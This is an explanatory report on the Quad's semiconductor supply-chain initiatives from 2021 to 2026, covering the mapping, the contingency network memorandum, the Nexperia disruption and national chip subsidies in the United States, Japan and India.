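# The Quad's semiconductor supply-chain initiatives, from the 2021 mapping to the contingency network

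## The 2021 commitment to map chip supply, and what the mapping produced

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It has no treaty, secretariat or common budget. Leaders meet at summits, foreign ministers meet separately, and working groups of officials continue the work between meetings. Three members cannot bind the fourth by vote, so all four governments must agree to any Quad announcement. Each government then carries out its part through its own ministries and at its own expense.

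ORF, an Indian think tank, describes the Quad as having grown beyond a purely strategic security dialogue. Semiconductors were part of that expansion. In September 2021 the four leaders agreed to map chip supply. A memorandum on a contingency network followed in 2024, and in October 2026 the foreign ministers announced a new effort to find chokepoints, meaning steps or inputs with so few suppliers that losing one would halt production elsewhere.

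### How a chip is made, and who is strong at which step

Producing a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. These stages fall into a few large steps, and different countries lead at each.

Engineers first design a chip, using electronic design automation software and licensing ready-made blocks of circuitry. The United States leads in design. Three firms that operate from there (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which Siemens owns) held about 70% of the software market in 2021. American companies also earned 62% of the revenue in 2018 among "fabless" companies, which design chips but do not manufacture them, according to *Siliconpolitik* by Kotasthane (2021), a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India. India's strength in design is its engineers. Most of the largest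 chip companies run design centres there that can handle a design from start to finish. But few Indian firms own the resulting products, which Kotasthane blames on a shortage of risk capital.

The factories also need machines and materials. In 2021 American firms had more than 40% of world sales of chipmaking equipment and Japanese firms had 29%, according to CSIS. Only the Dutch company ASML, which is outside the Quad, makes the extreme ultraviolet scanners that print the finest patterns. Japan's position is stronger in some materials than in machines. A single Japanese company, Shin-Etsu, sold 29.4% of the world's silicon wafers in 2020. According to Kotasthane, Japanese suppliers provide nearly 70% of the etching gas that removes unwanted material from a chip, and they dominate photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in patterning. Australia had no significant presence in design,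 manufacturing or packaging, but it has deposits of silica, gallium and indium and the mining industry to exploit them.

Fabrication, the printing of circuits onto wafers, happens in factories called fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the field, estimates that a fab for 3-nanometre chips costs more than $20 billion. Smaller nanometre numbers denote newer, denser chips. Taiwan took 73% of the world's contract fabrication revenue in 2018. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, reported in its yearly review, SIA (2021), that all logic chips below 10 nanometres, the most advanced kind, were made outside the United States in 2019. India had no large commercial fab.

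Assembly, test and packaging are the last steps, which turn a finished wafer into usable chips. They need more labour and less capital than the earlier steps, and high wages drove most of the work out of the United States and Japan decades ago. China and Taiwan now have most of the plants, although many of them use Japanese tools.

In 2021, the four countries together were very strong in every step before a wafer enters a leading-edge fab, and weak from that point on. A map of only those countries would have missed the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

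The shortage of 2020 to 2022 turned this from a concern for specialists into a matter for heads of government. Demand jumped during the pandemic, and chipmakers, which had spent decades cutting spare capacity to become more efficient, could not respond quickly. Carmakers suffered most visibly. CSIS cites an estimate by the US Commerce Department that the shortage cut American output by $240 billion in 2021, about 1% of GDP, and that the car industry built 7.7 million fewer vehicles because of it.

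### The wording of the commitment

The Quad's leaders held their first summit, by video, on 12 March 2021 and created three working groups, on vaccines, climate change, and critical and emerging technologies. Kotasthane noted the next month that the technology group was the vaguest of the three. The summit's fact sheet did not identify which technologies counted as critical.

By September the group had settled on four lines of work: technical standards, the deployment of 5G from a wider range of suppliers, "horizon-scanning" for new technologies, and technology supply chains. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), issued for the first in-person summit on 24 September, listed a step for each. The Quad would set up contact groups on standards for advanced communications and artificial intelligence. Its members had begun a dialogue with industry on 5G, and the horizon-scanning would start with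 biotechnology. For supply chains, the Quad would launch a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to "map capacity, identify vulnerabilities, and bolster supply-chain security" for chips and their "vital components". The aim was to help the members support a diverse and competitive market for secure critical technologies.

That is the whole entry. Two of its three verbs concern information, and only "bolster" implies that anyone would build, buy or stockpile anything. The entry includes no deadline, lead agency, funding or definition of "vital components". The governments also did not promise to publish what they found. They were more specific elsewhere in the same document, promising fellowships for 100 students a year and two to three low-emission shipping corridors by 2030.

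The leaders' joint statement of the same day describes a broader exercise: "We are mapping the supply chain of critical technologies and materials, including semiconductors" (quoted in Brookes, *Quad commitment on semiconductor supply chain, tech principles*). This wording suggests that the mapping had already begun and that it covered other technologies and their materials as well as chips. The Quad's later announcement of completion covered only chips, not the wider exercise.

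The Quad's semiconductor initiative is separate from the similarly named Supply Chain Resilience Initiative, which the trade ministers of Australia, India and Japan decided on in October 2020 without the United States. That scheme dealt with supply chains in general. Rajagopalan (2024), in *Critical Technologies supply chains*, explains that the three wanted to counter China's control over certain essential supplies.

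### What a useful map has to record

Mapping a supply chain means recording who makes each input, where, in what quantity, and what could replace it. Each of these is harder to establish than it looks, and location is the hardest.

A report that the Semiconductor Industry Association released on 9 October 2026 shows why. American chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials. According to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026), 95% of that goes to companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan, but only 68% of the inputs come from plants in those places. The gap is worth about $7 billion a year if the 68% is a share of all purchases, and about $8 billion if it is a share of the 95%. A tool that a Californian company assembles in Southeast Asia, for example, counts toward the 95% but not the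 68%.

Some of the remainder comes from China, which supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. That figure is apparently from the same study. Ruberry adds that China has about 90% of the rare earths the industry needs.

Chip statistics usually count sales by the country where a company has its headquarters. On that basis, the association's own factbook, SIA (2025), gives American companies 50.4% of world chip sales in 2024 and Japanese companies 8.2%. These shares show fairly well who earns the money, but they are a poor guide to which supplies an earthquake, a blockade or a closed port would stop.

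A supply map must also record where each company is headquartered, because a company's nationality decides whose law applies. In a Scroll.in interview, *Pranay Kotasthane makes the case for the Quad to take on China*, Kotasthane said that an American company may design a chip in India, and Washington can still forbid it to supply an Indian customer. A government can use plant addresses to assess its exposure to disaster, but to assess its exposure to another government's export rules, it needs the nationality of the plant's owner and often that of the firm that made the machines inside.

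CSIS counts fabs for lack of a better measure, but warns that the number is generally a poor guide to capacity. Fabs differ in how fast their machines run, how long a wafer takes to pass through, how many chips come out defective and how mature the process is. American companies led with 61 plants able to handle the large 12-inch wafers used in modern production, against about 44 for Taiwanese companies. That count alone would suggest that the United States was the stronger manufacturer, although only a few years earlier it had made none of the most advanced logic chips.

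Kotasthane observed that a single company dominates several of the most specialised steps, so one late shipment can disrupt the plans of thousands of firms downstream. A total for the whole market is useless for inputs like these. The map needs to name a second supplier, or state that there is none, and estimate how long a switch would take.

Companies hold most of this information and have reasons to guard it. In 2021 the US government asked chip firms and their suppliers a list of questions, including what role they played in the supply chain. In its reply, SIA (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association answered that question with a general account of American strengths and a reference to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a study it had already published with the Boston Consulting Group. A trade body could hardly have answered otherwise, but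 such an account doesn't show which factory depends on which chemical.

### Completion in Tokyo, and the missing map

The leaders met again in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, eight months after the launch. "We have mapped the Quad's capacity and vulnerabilities in global semiconductor supply chains," they announced, in a statement quoted in Sadler's *Quad countries finish mapping critical minerals vulnerabilities*. They also said they had decided to make better use of their complementary strengths to create a diverse and competitive chip market. Sadler's headline refers to critical minerals, but in the quoted sentence the leaders report mapping only semiconductor supply chains, not minerals or the other technologies included in the 2021 joint statement.

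The leaders announced that their four governments had looked at vulnerabilities in the supply chain, but did not identify the chips, materials, companies or places they had in mind. Sadler's report cites no underlying document, and the summit texts include no map, dataset or list of vulnerabilities. It is unconfirmed whether the governments released one elsewhere. Until one is produced, "the Quad's map" is best treated as a document known only from the leaders' statements.

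The Quad may have had good reasons to keep its mapping private. A list of single points of failure would be as useful to an adversary as to the Quad's members, and companies may have supplied data in confidence. Both explanations are inferences, and they account only for withholding the details, since governments do publish summaries of this kind of work. The US Commerce Department, for example, surveyed organisations that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States, and its Bureau of Industry and Security published the key findings in December 2023 (BIS 2023). A Quad summary at the same level of generality would have let outsiders judge whether the mapping went beyond what the industry had already published about itself.

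In Tokyo, the Quad did publish a Common Statement of Principles on Critical Technology Supply Chains, which names no country as a target. *重要技術サプライチェーンに関する原則の共通声明*, the provisional Japanese translation from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, groups the principles under three headings: security, transparency, and autonomy and integrity. Under the principles, suppliers should build security into their products. Buyers should prefer companies that are open about their supply chains and avoid those that obscure weaknesses or do not understand them. Governments will work with industry to assess whether suppliers behave ethically and in line with international law, and whether a foreign government could restrict their freedom to make their own decisions.

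The principles are voluntary and expressly preserve each country's right to make its own decisions about the resources and supply of critical technologies. The passage closest to the mapping is under transparency, where the governments say that openness helps identify bottlenecks and helps organisations decide whether they need another source for an important input. The text leaves that decision to the buyer and creates no duty to report a shortage and no channel for doing so. The 2024 memorandum was meant to address this gap.

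Rajagopalan describes the principles as an attempt to use the members' complementary strengths to promote diversity and competition in the semiconductor market. This description fits the leaders' statement better than it fits the principles, which do not mention semiconductors.

### What analysts asked for, and what they got

Kotasthane had made the fullest case for a Quad chip partnership five months before the initiative began. He began by arguing that self-sufficiency fails, because a country that tries to make all its own chips must pay for a leading-edge fab and then pay for another a few years later, when the first has fallen behind. His example was TSMC's planned $12 billion plant in Arizona, due to open in 2024 with a process that would no longer be the newest. Fabrication is also only one step in the supply chain, and even Intel, which then made most of the chips it designed, relied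 on 16,000 suppliers around the world.

He therefore thought governments should aim lower. They first need enough redundancy that no adversary, by which he meant China, can dominate the chain, and then enough expertise at every step to outpace that adversary and, if necessary, constrain it. Cooperation serves both aims at lower cost than self-sufficiency, and the Quad's members contribute different strengths: American design, Japanese materials, Indian engineers and Australian minerals.

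Kotasthane's argument is weakest in its choice of group. If membership depends on complementary strengths, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have a better claim than Australia, and he conceded that the Quad lacked leading-edge manufacturing. He defended the choice on political grounds, arguing that only the four Quad governments had a clear shared motive and that others would hedge or wait. He thought the Quad should therefore begin alone and bring in Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union later. That is a reasonable case for starting with the Quad, but the partnership he wanted could not have secured the most advanced chips until it expanded.

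Kotasthane welcomed the September 2021 announcement as a first step. In *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, published that October, he called for a consortium to manage a jointly held resilience fund and plan new fabs across the four countries, possibly including plants for older chips, at 45 nanometres and above, in India, Japan or Australia. He also wanted joint work on open chip standards such as RISC-V, a free alternative to the instruction sets that Intel and Arm license, and easier movement of engineers between the four countries. The Takshashila Institution's *In Quad's Semiconductor Gambit against China, India Stands to Gain*, which Maritime Gateway republished as *In Quad summit India secures its semiconductor supplies*, made much the same proposals and added a centre of excellence in each member country.

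On the day of the Tokyo summit, Kotasthane, Downey and Ezell (2022), in *3 Ideas For 4 Countries Hunting For Chips*, told readers of *The Times of India* to expect "a concrete action plan" under the initiative. They again argued that no country can supply itself with chips, since a typical chip crosses at least four countries and travels 25,000 miles during production. *Three Ideas for Four Countries Hunting for Chips*, a summary published by Ezell's think tank, ITIF, repeats the argument but does not list the three ideas. The leaders announced that day that they had finished the mapping and decided to make better use of their complementary strengths in chips, which fell short of an action plan.

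Of the proposals themselves, the Quad clearly adopted the most general one, that semiconductors should be a priority. It had done so by September 2021, though nothing shows that Kotasthane's paper was the reason. On the rest the record of those two summits is thin:

| Proposal | Nearest thing in the Quad's announcements of 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to plan new fabs, with a joint fund | The Quad Investors Network, an independent group of private investors |
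| Common standards for chips | Contact groups on standards for advanced communications and AI |
| Easier movement of chip engineers | Fellowships for 100 students a year at American universities |
| Later entry of Taiwan, South Korea and others | An open invitation to all countries to follow the 2022 principles |

The investors' network came closest to serving the purpose analysts had in mind. The leaders announced it in Tokyo to widen access to capital for critical technologies, and it later set up a semiconductor expert group of investors, researchers, policymakers and people from industry, according to International Business Times' *India's Moment To Get Chips Off The Block*. But the network can only introduce investors to projects. It has no pooled public money to pay for fabs that the market would not build, as the fund Kotasthane had proposed was meant to do.

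Quad members made chip agreements in pairs in the year after the Tokyo summit. The Tribune listed India's for the first seven months of 2023: a pact with Japan on research, design, manufacturing and supply chains, an $825 million investment by the American memory maker Micron, and $400 million from Applied Materials, an American equipment company. It also listed a minerals partnership with Australia focused on lithium and cobalt, which are mainly battery materials.

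## The 2024 memorandum on a contingency network, and what followed it

The Quad's leaders announced the channel that the 2022 principles lacked in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024.

### Two sentences in Wilmington

*Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia* (Biden, Albanese and colleagues, 2024), better known as the Wilmington Declaration, contains two sentences on semiconductors. In the first, the leaders said they would keep cooperating on chips by making better use of their complementary strengths. This nearly repeats what they said in Tokyo in 2022, with the added aim to "enhance resilience of Quad's semiconductor supply chains". In the second, they welcomed a memorandum of cooperation among the four governments on a new body called the Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network.

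A memorandum of cooperation is a written statement of what governments intend to do together, and it is normally not legally binding. The declaration's two sentences on the network include no budget, secretariat or starting date, and no duty to share supplies in a shortage. The leaders gave figures for other technology projects in the same declaration. They had pledged about $20 million for a telecoms network in Palau, and they offered more than $7.5 million for joint research on AI in farming.

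Informist's *Quad announce co-operation to address semiconductor supply-chain risks* (2024), a newswire report from the following day, reports that the leaders had welcomed the "finalisation" of the memorandum, which was meant to help the four countries work together on risks in the chip supply chain. That purpose is broad enough to cover anything from a telephone list to a shared stockpile. Informist was apparently following the summit's fact sheet.

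"Finalisation" suggests that officials had agreed on the text of the chip memorandum, but not necessarily that anyone had signed it. In the next paragraph of the declaration, the leaders welcomed "the recent signing" of a different memorandum, between their science agencies. The chip memorandum may therefore have been unsigned on the day of the summit, though this is an inference from a few words in the declaration.

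The signatory ministries and the signing date are unconfirmed, as is whether any of the four governments has published the memorandum. The best clue to the ministries comes from a White House briefing two days later. Josh Rubin, a National Security Council official, mentioned the memorandum and then said he expected chips to come up at the first meeting of the Quad's commerce and industry ministers, according to ANI's *Semiconductors on agenda of 1st Quad Commerce and Industry ministers meeting* (2024). This suggests that the trade and industry ministries signed it, but Rubin did not say so.

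### How an early-warning network works

The terms of several similar arrangements are public. Broadly, someone reports a disruption, officials alert their counterparts abroad through named contacts, and the governments share what they know and then try to coordinate a response.

The United States already had a system for the first step. Any company or other party that knows of an actual or likely disruption can e-mail a description to the Commerce Department, according to the International Trade Administration's *Semiconductor Alert Mechanism*. Officials at the administration, an agency within the department, review messages as they arrive and follow up where necessary. They may share the information with other American agencies or use it when they approach foreign governments. Senders must mark information as confidential if they want it kept within the US government.

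Reporting is voluntary, so the system works only if companies see some benefit in disclosing problems. The confidentiality rule is sensible, and companies would probably not report without it. But the details they are most likely to protect, such as how many weeks of stock they hold or which customers depend on which parts, are also the ones foreign officials would most want. U.S. officials could therefore learn a good deal from a report but be able to share little of it with their Japanese or Indian counterparts.

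The closest public model for the second step is the 2023 *Memorandum of Cooperation on Semiconductors* between Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the European Commission. The two sides say they intend to develop a joint early-warning mechanism for chips by setting up points of contact and a way of sharing information. A point of contact is an official or office that the other side knows to call, which saves time when a factory has just stopped and nobody is sure whose responsibility it is.

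That memorandum also covers research, skills, uses for advanced chips, and openness about subsidies. It creates no legal obligations and has no financial implications, and either side can end it by ceasing to take part. Its two-sentence passage on early warning leaves the specific arrangements for later, so it does not specify how serious a disruption must be to trigger an alert, or how quickly the other side should reply. Publishing the Quad's memorandum might therefore reveal less about the network than one would hope.

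The third step is pooling information. In a memorandum of 9 September 2024, twelve days before the Wilmington summit, Australia, Britain and the United States set up a group to share data and act jointly on important supply chains, according to the UK government's *UK, US and Australia sign supply chain resilience pact* (2024). The group was to begin with a pilot in telecommunications, in which the three governments would monitor risks and write procedures for sharing their findings and responding together. Pooling helps because each government sees a different part of the chain. One may know that a chemical plant has closed, while another knows which of its own factories are about to run out of the chemical.

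The Department of Homeland Security signed the memorandum for the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry, which signed for Australia. The chip alert system belongs to the Commerce Department. A foreign official reporting a shortage could therefore have at least two agencies to contact in Washington, and it is not public which one the Quad's network uses.

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group of 14 countries that includes all four Quad members, has gone furthest on the fourth step. Its members signed a supply-chain agreement in November 2023 that created a Crisis Response Network. A government that faces or expects a serious disruption can use the network as an emergency channel and ask the others to meet. They can then help it find other suppliers or shipping routes. Although this is a formal international agreement rather than a memorandum, it does not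 require any member to hand over scarce goods.

Judging by these examples, the Quad's network, if it is operating, probably consists of contact officials in each government and some procedure for exchanging information. It probably does not include a stockpile or a promise by members to supply one another first. None of the four comparable arrangements contains either, and a stockpile would need funding, which the leaders never mentioned.

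The same examples raise the question of what the Quad's network adds, since its members already had an emergency channel for goods in general under the Indo-Pacific framework. A separate channel for chips could still be worthwhile, because specialists could staff it and four governments may share sensitive information more readily than fourteen, but the Quad leaders did not make this argument themselves.

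### What a warning could have done about Nexperia

A stoppage in autumn 2025 gives some idea of what such a network could do. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple, inexpensive chips used throughout modern cars. Its main wafer plants are in Europe, but about 70% of their chips go to China for packaging.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished parts. Nexperia warned customers around 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries. By the end of the month Honda had halted production at a car plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada.

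If the Quad's network had been running as described above, someone would first have had to report the problem. Nexperia knew about the ban at once, but it had no duty to tell any Quad government, and the Netherlands is not a member. Carmakers were badly placed to report it because they mostly buy finished components, such as control units, and may not know whose diodes are inside. If officials in Washington or Tokyo had heard about the ban on 4 October, they would have known about six days before the company warned its customers. That would have been enough time to count stocks and place some orders, but not to approve a replacement part for use in a car, which usually takes months of testing.

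Pooling would probably have helped more. American and Japanese companies, including onsemi, Rohm and Toshiba, make similar kinds of chip. Officials in the two countries could have asked them which Nexperia parts they could replace and how soon, and compared the answers with a list of the factories closest to stopping. They might also have calmed some of the panic buying that makes any shortage worse. (A warning can cause panic buying too, which is a fair argument for keeping the channel between governments closed to the public.)

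No member of the network could have packaged the stranded wafers or lifted the Chinese ban. Shipments began to recover in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met and Beijing exempted chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Political bargaining reopened the supply, but the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company remained in dispute.

Information would have been most useful well before October, when carmakers still had time to arrange a second source. A map of where each supplier packages its chips would have shown that a European product depended on plants in China. The Quad had declared its mapping complete in 2022, but it is unknown whether that work covered cheap automotive chips or recorded each supplier's packaging sites.

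Another difficulty is that governments sometimes cause the disruption. On 29 September, the day before the Dutch order, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Wingtech was on the blacklist, so the rule covered Nexperia. Officials rarely tell foreign colleagues about such measures in advance, and a network of contact points is unlikely to change that.

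It is not publicly known whether anyone used the Quad's network during the Nexperia affair.

### The two years after Wilmington

Rubin had said that the commerce and industry ministers would meet "in the coming months", and ANI expected their meeting to lay the groundwork for further cooperation on chips. It is unconfirmed whether they met. Rubin also said that the four governments had promised to seek "robust funding for Quad priorities" through their own budgets, but Rubin did not say that any of the money was for chips.

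The Associated Press (2026) reported that the four countries had hoped to hold the next leaders' summit in India in 2025, but that strains between Washington and New Delhi, including a dispute over tariffs, delayed it. The leaders did not meet again until November 2026, by which time Donald Trump led the United States and Takaichi Sanae led Japan. In the meantime, the Quad continued through meetings of foreign ministers. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said in *EAM’s statement to the Press* (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, 2026) that the ministers met twice in 2025.

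By the time the Quad's ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026, during an energy crisis brought on by the war with Iran, their attention had moved to other supplies. They launched one initiative on energy security and another on critical minerals. ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, identified these as the focus of the Quad's economic work that spring. The minerals framework aimed to raise up to $20 billion in public and private support. Chipmakers need minerals such as gallium, but securing them is a different task from warning a carmaker about a disruption in the supply of diodes. It is unconfirmed whether the ministers mentioned the 2024 memorandum in any of their statements from 2025 or from the New Delhi meeting.

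A general loss of momentum can't fully explain the lack of news about the contingency network, because other promises from Wilmington did move forward. The ports conference planned for India in 2025 took place that October, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) on the New Delhi meeting. The leaders had also planned a joint coast guard voyage, and the four countries had completed their second by October 2026. A logistics network for disaster relief, which began as a pilot at the summit, had reached its second tabletop exercise.

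This comparison counts only moderately against the chip network, because conferences and voyages are public events, whereas officials could exchange contact details and hold regular calls without anyone outside noticing. Still, one would expect a working network to produce occasional public evidence of activity, such as an exercise, a meeting of the contact officials or a line in a fact sheet, and none has come to light.

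### A new search for chokepoints

The Quad foreign ministers took up semiconductors again in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, at a meeting of about 40 minutes alongside a G20 gathering. The US State Department issued the resulting statement as a media note titled "Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security", which Targeted News Service lists among that day's releases.

At their meeting in Atlanta, the Quad foreign ministers announced a new effort to identify chokepoints in the supply chains for advanced semiconductors and AI equipment before a disruption occurs, according to 日本時事新聞's *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official text. EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) gives the same account in English and uses the verb "map". Neither report gives a deadline, lead agency or budget for the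 work. The ministers did announce more than $85 million to help countries in the region obtain trusted AI, and $10 million from the United States for plants that recover minerals from waste.

Neither report connects the new effort with the mapping of 2021 and 2022 or with the 2024 memorandum, and it is unconfirmed whether the full official text does. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministers did cite another 2024 agreement, a memorandum of cooperation under which they said their export credit agencies would meet in Tokyo on 18 November.

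The Atlanta effort appears to repeat much of the 2021 commitment, which was also to identify vulnerabilities in chip supply. The work may need repeating because a map from early 2022 predates the boom in AI data centres, which use far more than processors, and because companies have since opened and moved plants. The first map may also have been too general to use, or the officials who made it may have moved on and nobody kept it up to date. These explanations are guesses, and the public record does not show which are correct.

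The word "advanced" in the Japanese account could exclude chips like Nexperia's, which are among the least advanced made but whose loss still stopped car production. If the officials study only leading-edge chips and AI hardware, which are already widely watched, they could miss the next shortage of a part that costs a few cents.

The ministers cited "economic coercion" as the background to all this, meaning arbitrary export restrictions and policies that flood world markets with excess goods. *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026, Reuters) notes that they did not name China, although Japan had sharply criticized Beijing's limits on mineral exports. The ministers also praised Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

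The four leaders finally met in Manila on 17 November. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) does not mention semiconductors, the contingency network or the search for chokepoints. The closest the leaders came was to say that "we are securing critical supply chains" and to repeat the ministers' concern about export restrictions. They took up another item from Atlanta, the accelerator through which they intend to fund and coordinate AI projects in the region. They also announced a forum for business leaders in early 2027. Chips could come up there, though the leaders described its purpose as closer business ties and commercial deals.

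The omission does not necessarily mean cancellation. The press release is short, and the leaders also left out the critical minerals framework, which their ministers had launched only six months before. Still, a chip programme had featured at the summits of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the leaders in Manila evidently did not consider it important enough to mention.

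## Chip subsidies in the United States, Japan and India

The Quad has no money of its own for chips, but the United States, Japan and India have each committed billions of dollars to plants at home. These national programmes influence where companies make chips more than any Quad statement does. All three governments pay part of the cost of building a plant, though they set the amount in very different ways.

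### The United States

Congress authorised grants for chip plants in a defence law for fiscal 2021 and provided the money in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. The act appropriated $52.7 billion. Of this, $39 billion was for plants that make chips or their inputs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Another $11 billion was for research, and most of the rest went to the Defense Department. Companies could also claim a tax credit of 25% of their investment in chip plants, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025.

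The tax credit has a fixed rate, but the Commerce Department negotiates each grant. It told the first applicants to expect grants of 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion, for example, came to 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to spend in Texas. The largest packages went to TSMC in Arizona (up to $11.6 billion, including loans), Intel ($7.9 billion) and Micron ($6.4 billion). By January 2025, about 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips and 10% was for current and older types.

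Recipients also agreed not to substantially expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after an award. Under the department's 2023 rules, a company can enlarge an existing advanced plant in those countries by up to 5%, and a plant for older chips by up to 10%. It can build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of the output ends up in products used in the host country. The department can reclaim the whole award from a company that breaks the terms. Unlike export controls, these limits apply only to companies that take the money, but those include Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which all had large plants in China.

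In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act. His administration renegotiated the awards instead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received a further $275 million.

In August 2025 the US government converted Intel's awards into a 9.9% stake, then worth $8.9 billion. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Commerce Department dropped Intel's unmet milestones as part of the deal and counted all six of its projects as complete because the company had already spent enough to qualify. Without the milestones, the government had no contractual means of getting the plants finished. Intel had by then postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026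 to 2030.

ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) opposed the Intel deal while it was still a plan, arguing that Congress had designed the grants to close the gap between the cost of making chips in America and in other countries. Later figures support this objection. Intel gave shares worth $8.9 billion for $8.9 billion in funding, and USA Rare Earth later gave $277 million in equity for a $277 million grant. At those prices, a company is selling shares rather than receiving a subsidy. Such companies have only the tax credit to close the gap, and unless Congress extends it, the credit covers only projects that start construction before 31 December 2026.

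By mid-July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April, including $7.9 billion to Intel. Commerce had also cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the research programme's $11 billion, and GAO found that it had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements by other means.

Congress gave the State Department $500 million over five years, about 1% of the act's total, for an International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. This is the one part of the act meant for spending abroad, and it has to cover telecommunications as well as chips. CSIS's *Protect, Promote, Secure* called the fund's targets ambitious for "relatively little capital". *State Department Rolls Out Plans for CHIPS Act Fund* (Thomas, 2023) reported that the department planned to spend some of the money on diversifying the mining, processing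 and recycling of minerals for chipmaking. In September 2024, less than two weeks before the Wilmington summit, the department announced a partnership with India under the fund. According to ExecutiveGov's *State Department Seeks to Expand Global Semicon Ecosystem via Partnership With India* (2024), the first step was to assess India's chip industry, regulations, workforce and infrastructure, and any joint projects were to follow from the results. It is unconfirmed whether any did.

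### Japan

Japan's main subsidy for chip plants is based on a 5G equipment law that parliament amended in December 2021 to let the government pay up to half the cost of an advanced plant. In return, a company must normally keep producing for at least ten years, raise output when supplies are tight, and protect its technology. The promise to raise output goes further than anything the Quad has announced, but companies make it only to the Japanese government.

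TSMC was the first to benefit. In June 2022 Japan approved up to ¥476 billion (about $3.0 billion) for a plant in Kumamoto that TSMC runs with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, and in February 2024 it promised up to ¥732 billion (about $4.7 billion) for a second plant next door. The first plant, which TSMC completed in 2024, makes older types of chip for products such as cars and cameras. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second is to make leading-edge chips, which are more advanced than the type TSMC first planned to make there. It is unconfirmed whether the government has changed the subsidy to match.

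In November 2024 Japan's prime minister, Ishiba Shigeru, announced a framework for chips and AI worth at least ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion was for subsidies and research contracts and ¥4 trillion for investment and loan guarantees. The government hoped this would generate ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years. Until then the industry ministry had relied heavily on supplementary budgets, which made it hard for a company planning a fab over five or six years to know whether more support would come. The framework reduces this uncertainty, but parliament still has to approve each year's funding.

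The biggest beneficiary is Rapidus, founded in 2022 by eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT. It is building a plant in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre chips with IBM technology. State support since fiscal 2022 will total up to ¥2.454 trillion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). This support has no fixed percentage cap. Rapidus expects to need ¥7 trillion, up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

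Private investors have been much more cautious than the state. In a February 2026 funding round, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion in Rapidus, about 7% of what the state has promised. The government added ¥100 billion and became the largest shareholder, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). The government limited its share of the votes to 11.5%, which can rise to as much as 40% if the company gets into trouble. It invested under a separate law, the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production* (2026).

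The government invested another ¥150 billion in Rapidus in June 2026, and in October the industry ministry planned a further ¥400 billion through fiscal 2029, which would bring the state's equity to ¥650 billion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Kwon (2026) explains in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* that Rapidus needs the capital partly because it hopes to borrow about ¥2 trillion from banks. In November the company was still aiming to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028), according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*.

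### India

India subsidises chipmaking through schemes that the cabinet approves and the electronics ministry notifies, rather than through a dedicated act of parliament. The government notified the first phase on 21 December 2021 with a budget of ₹760 billion, or about $10 billion at the time. The India Semiconductor Mission, an agency under the ministry, runs the programme.

India pays a far larger share of each project than the United States does. From September 2022 the central government covered half the capital cost, and state governments added around 20%. They pay as the company spends, rather than afterwards. In Rediff's *ISM 2.0*, the ministry official Krishnan said that in "all these years" no other programme of industrial support had been as generous.

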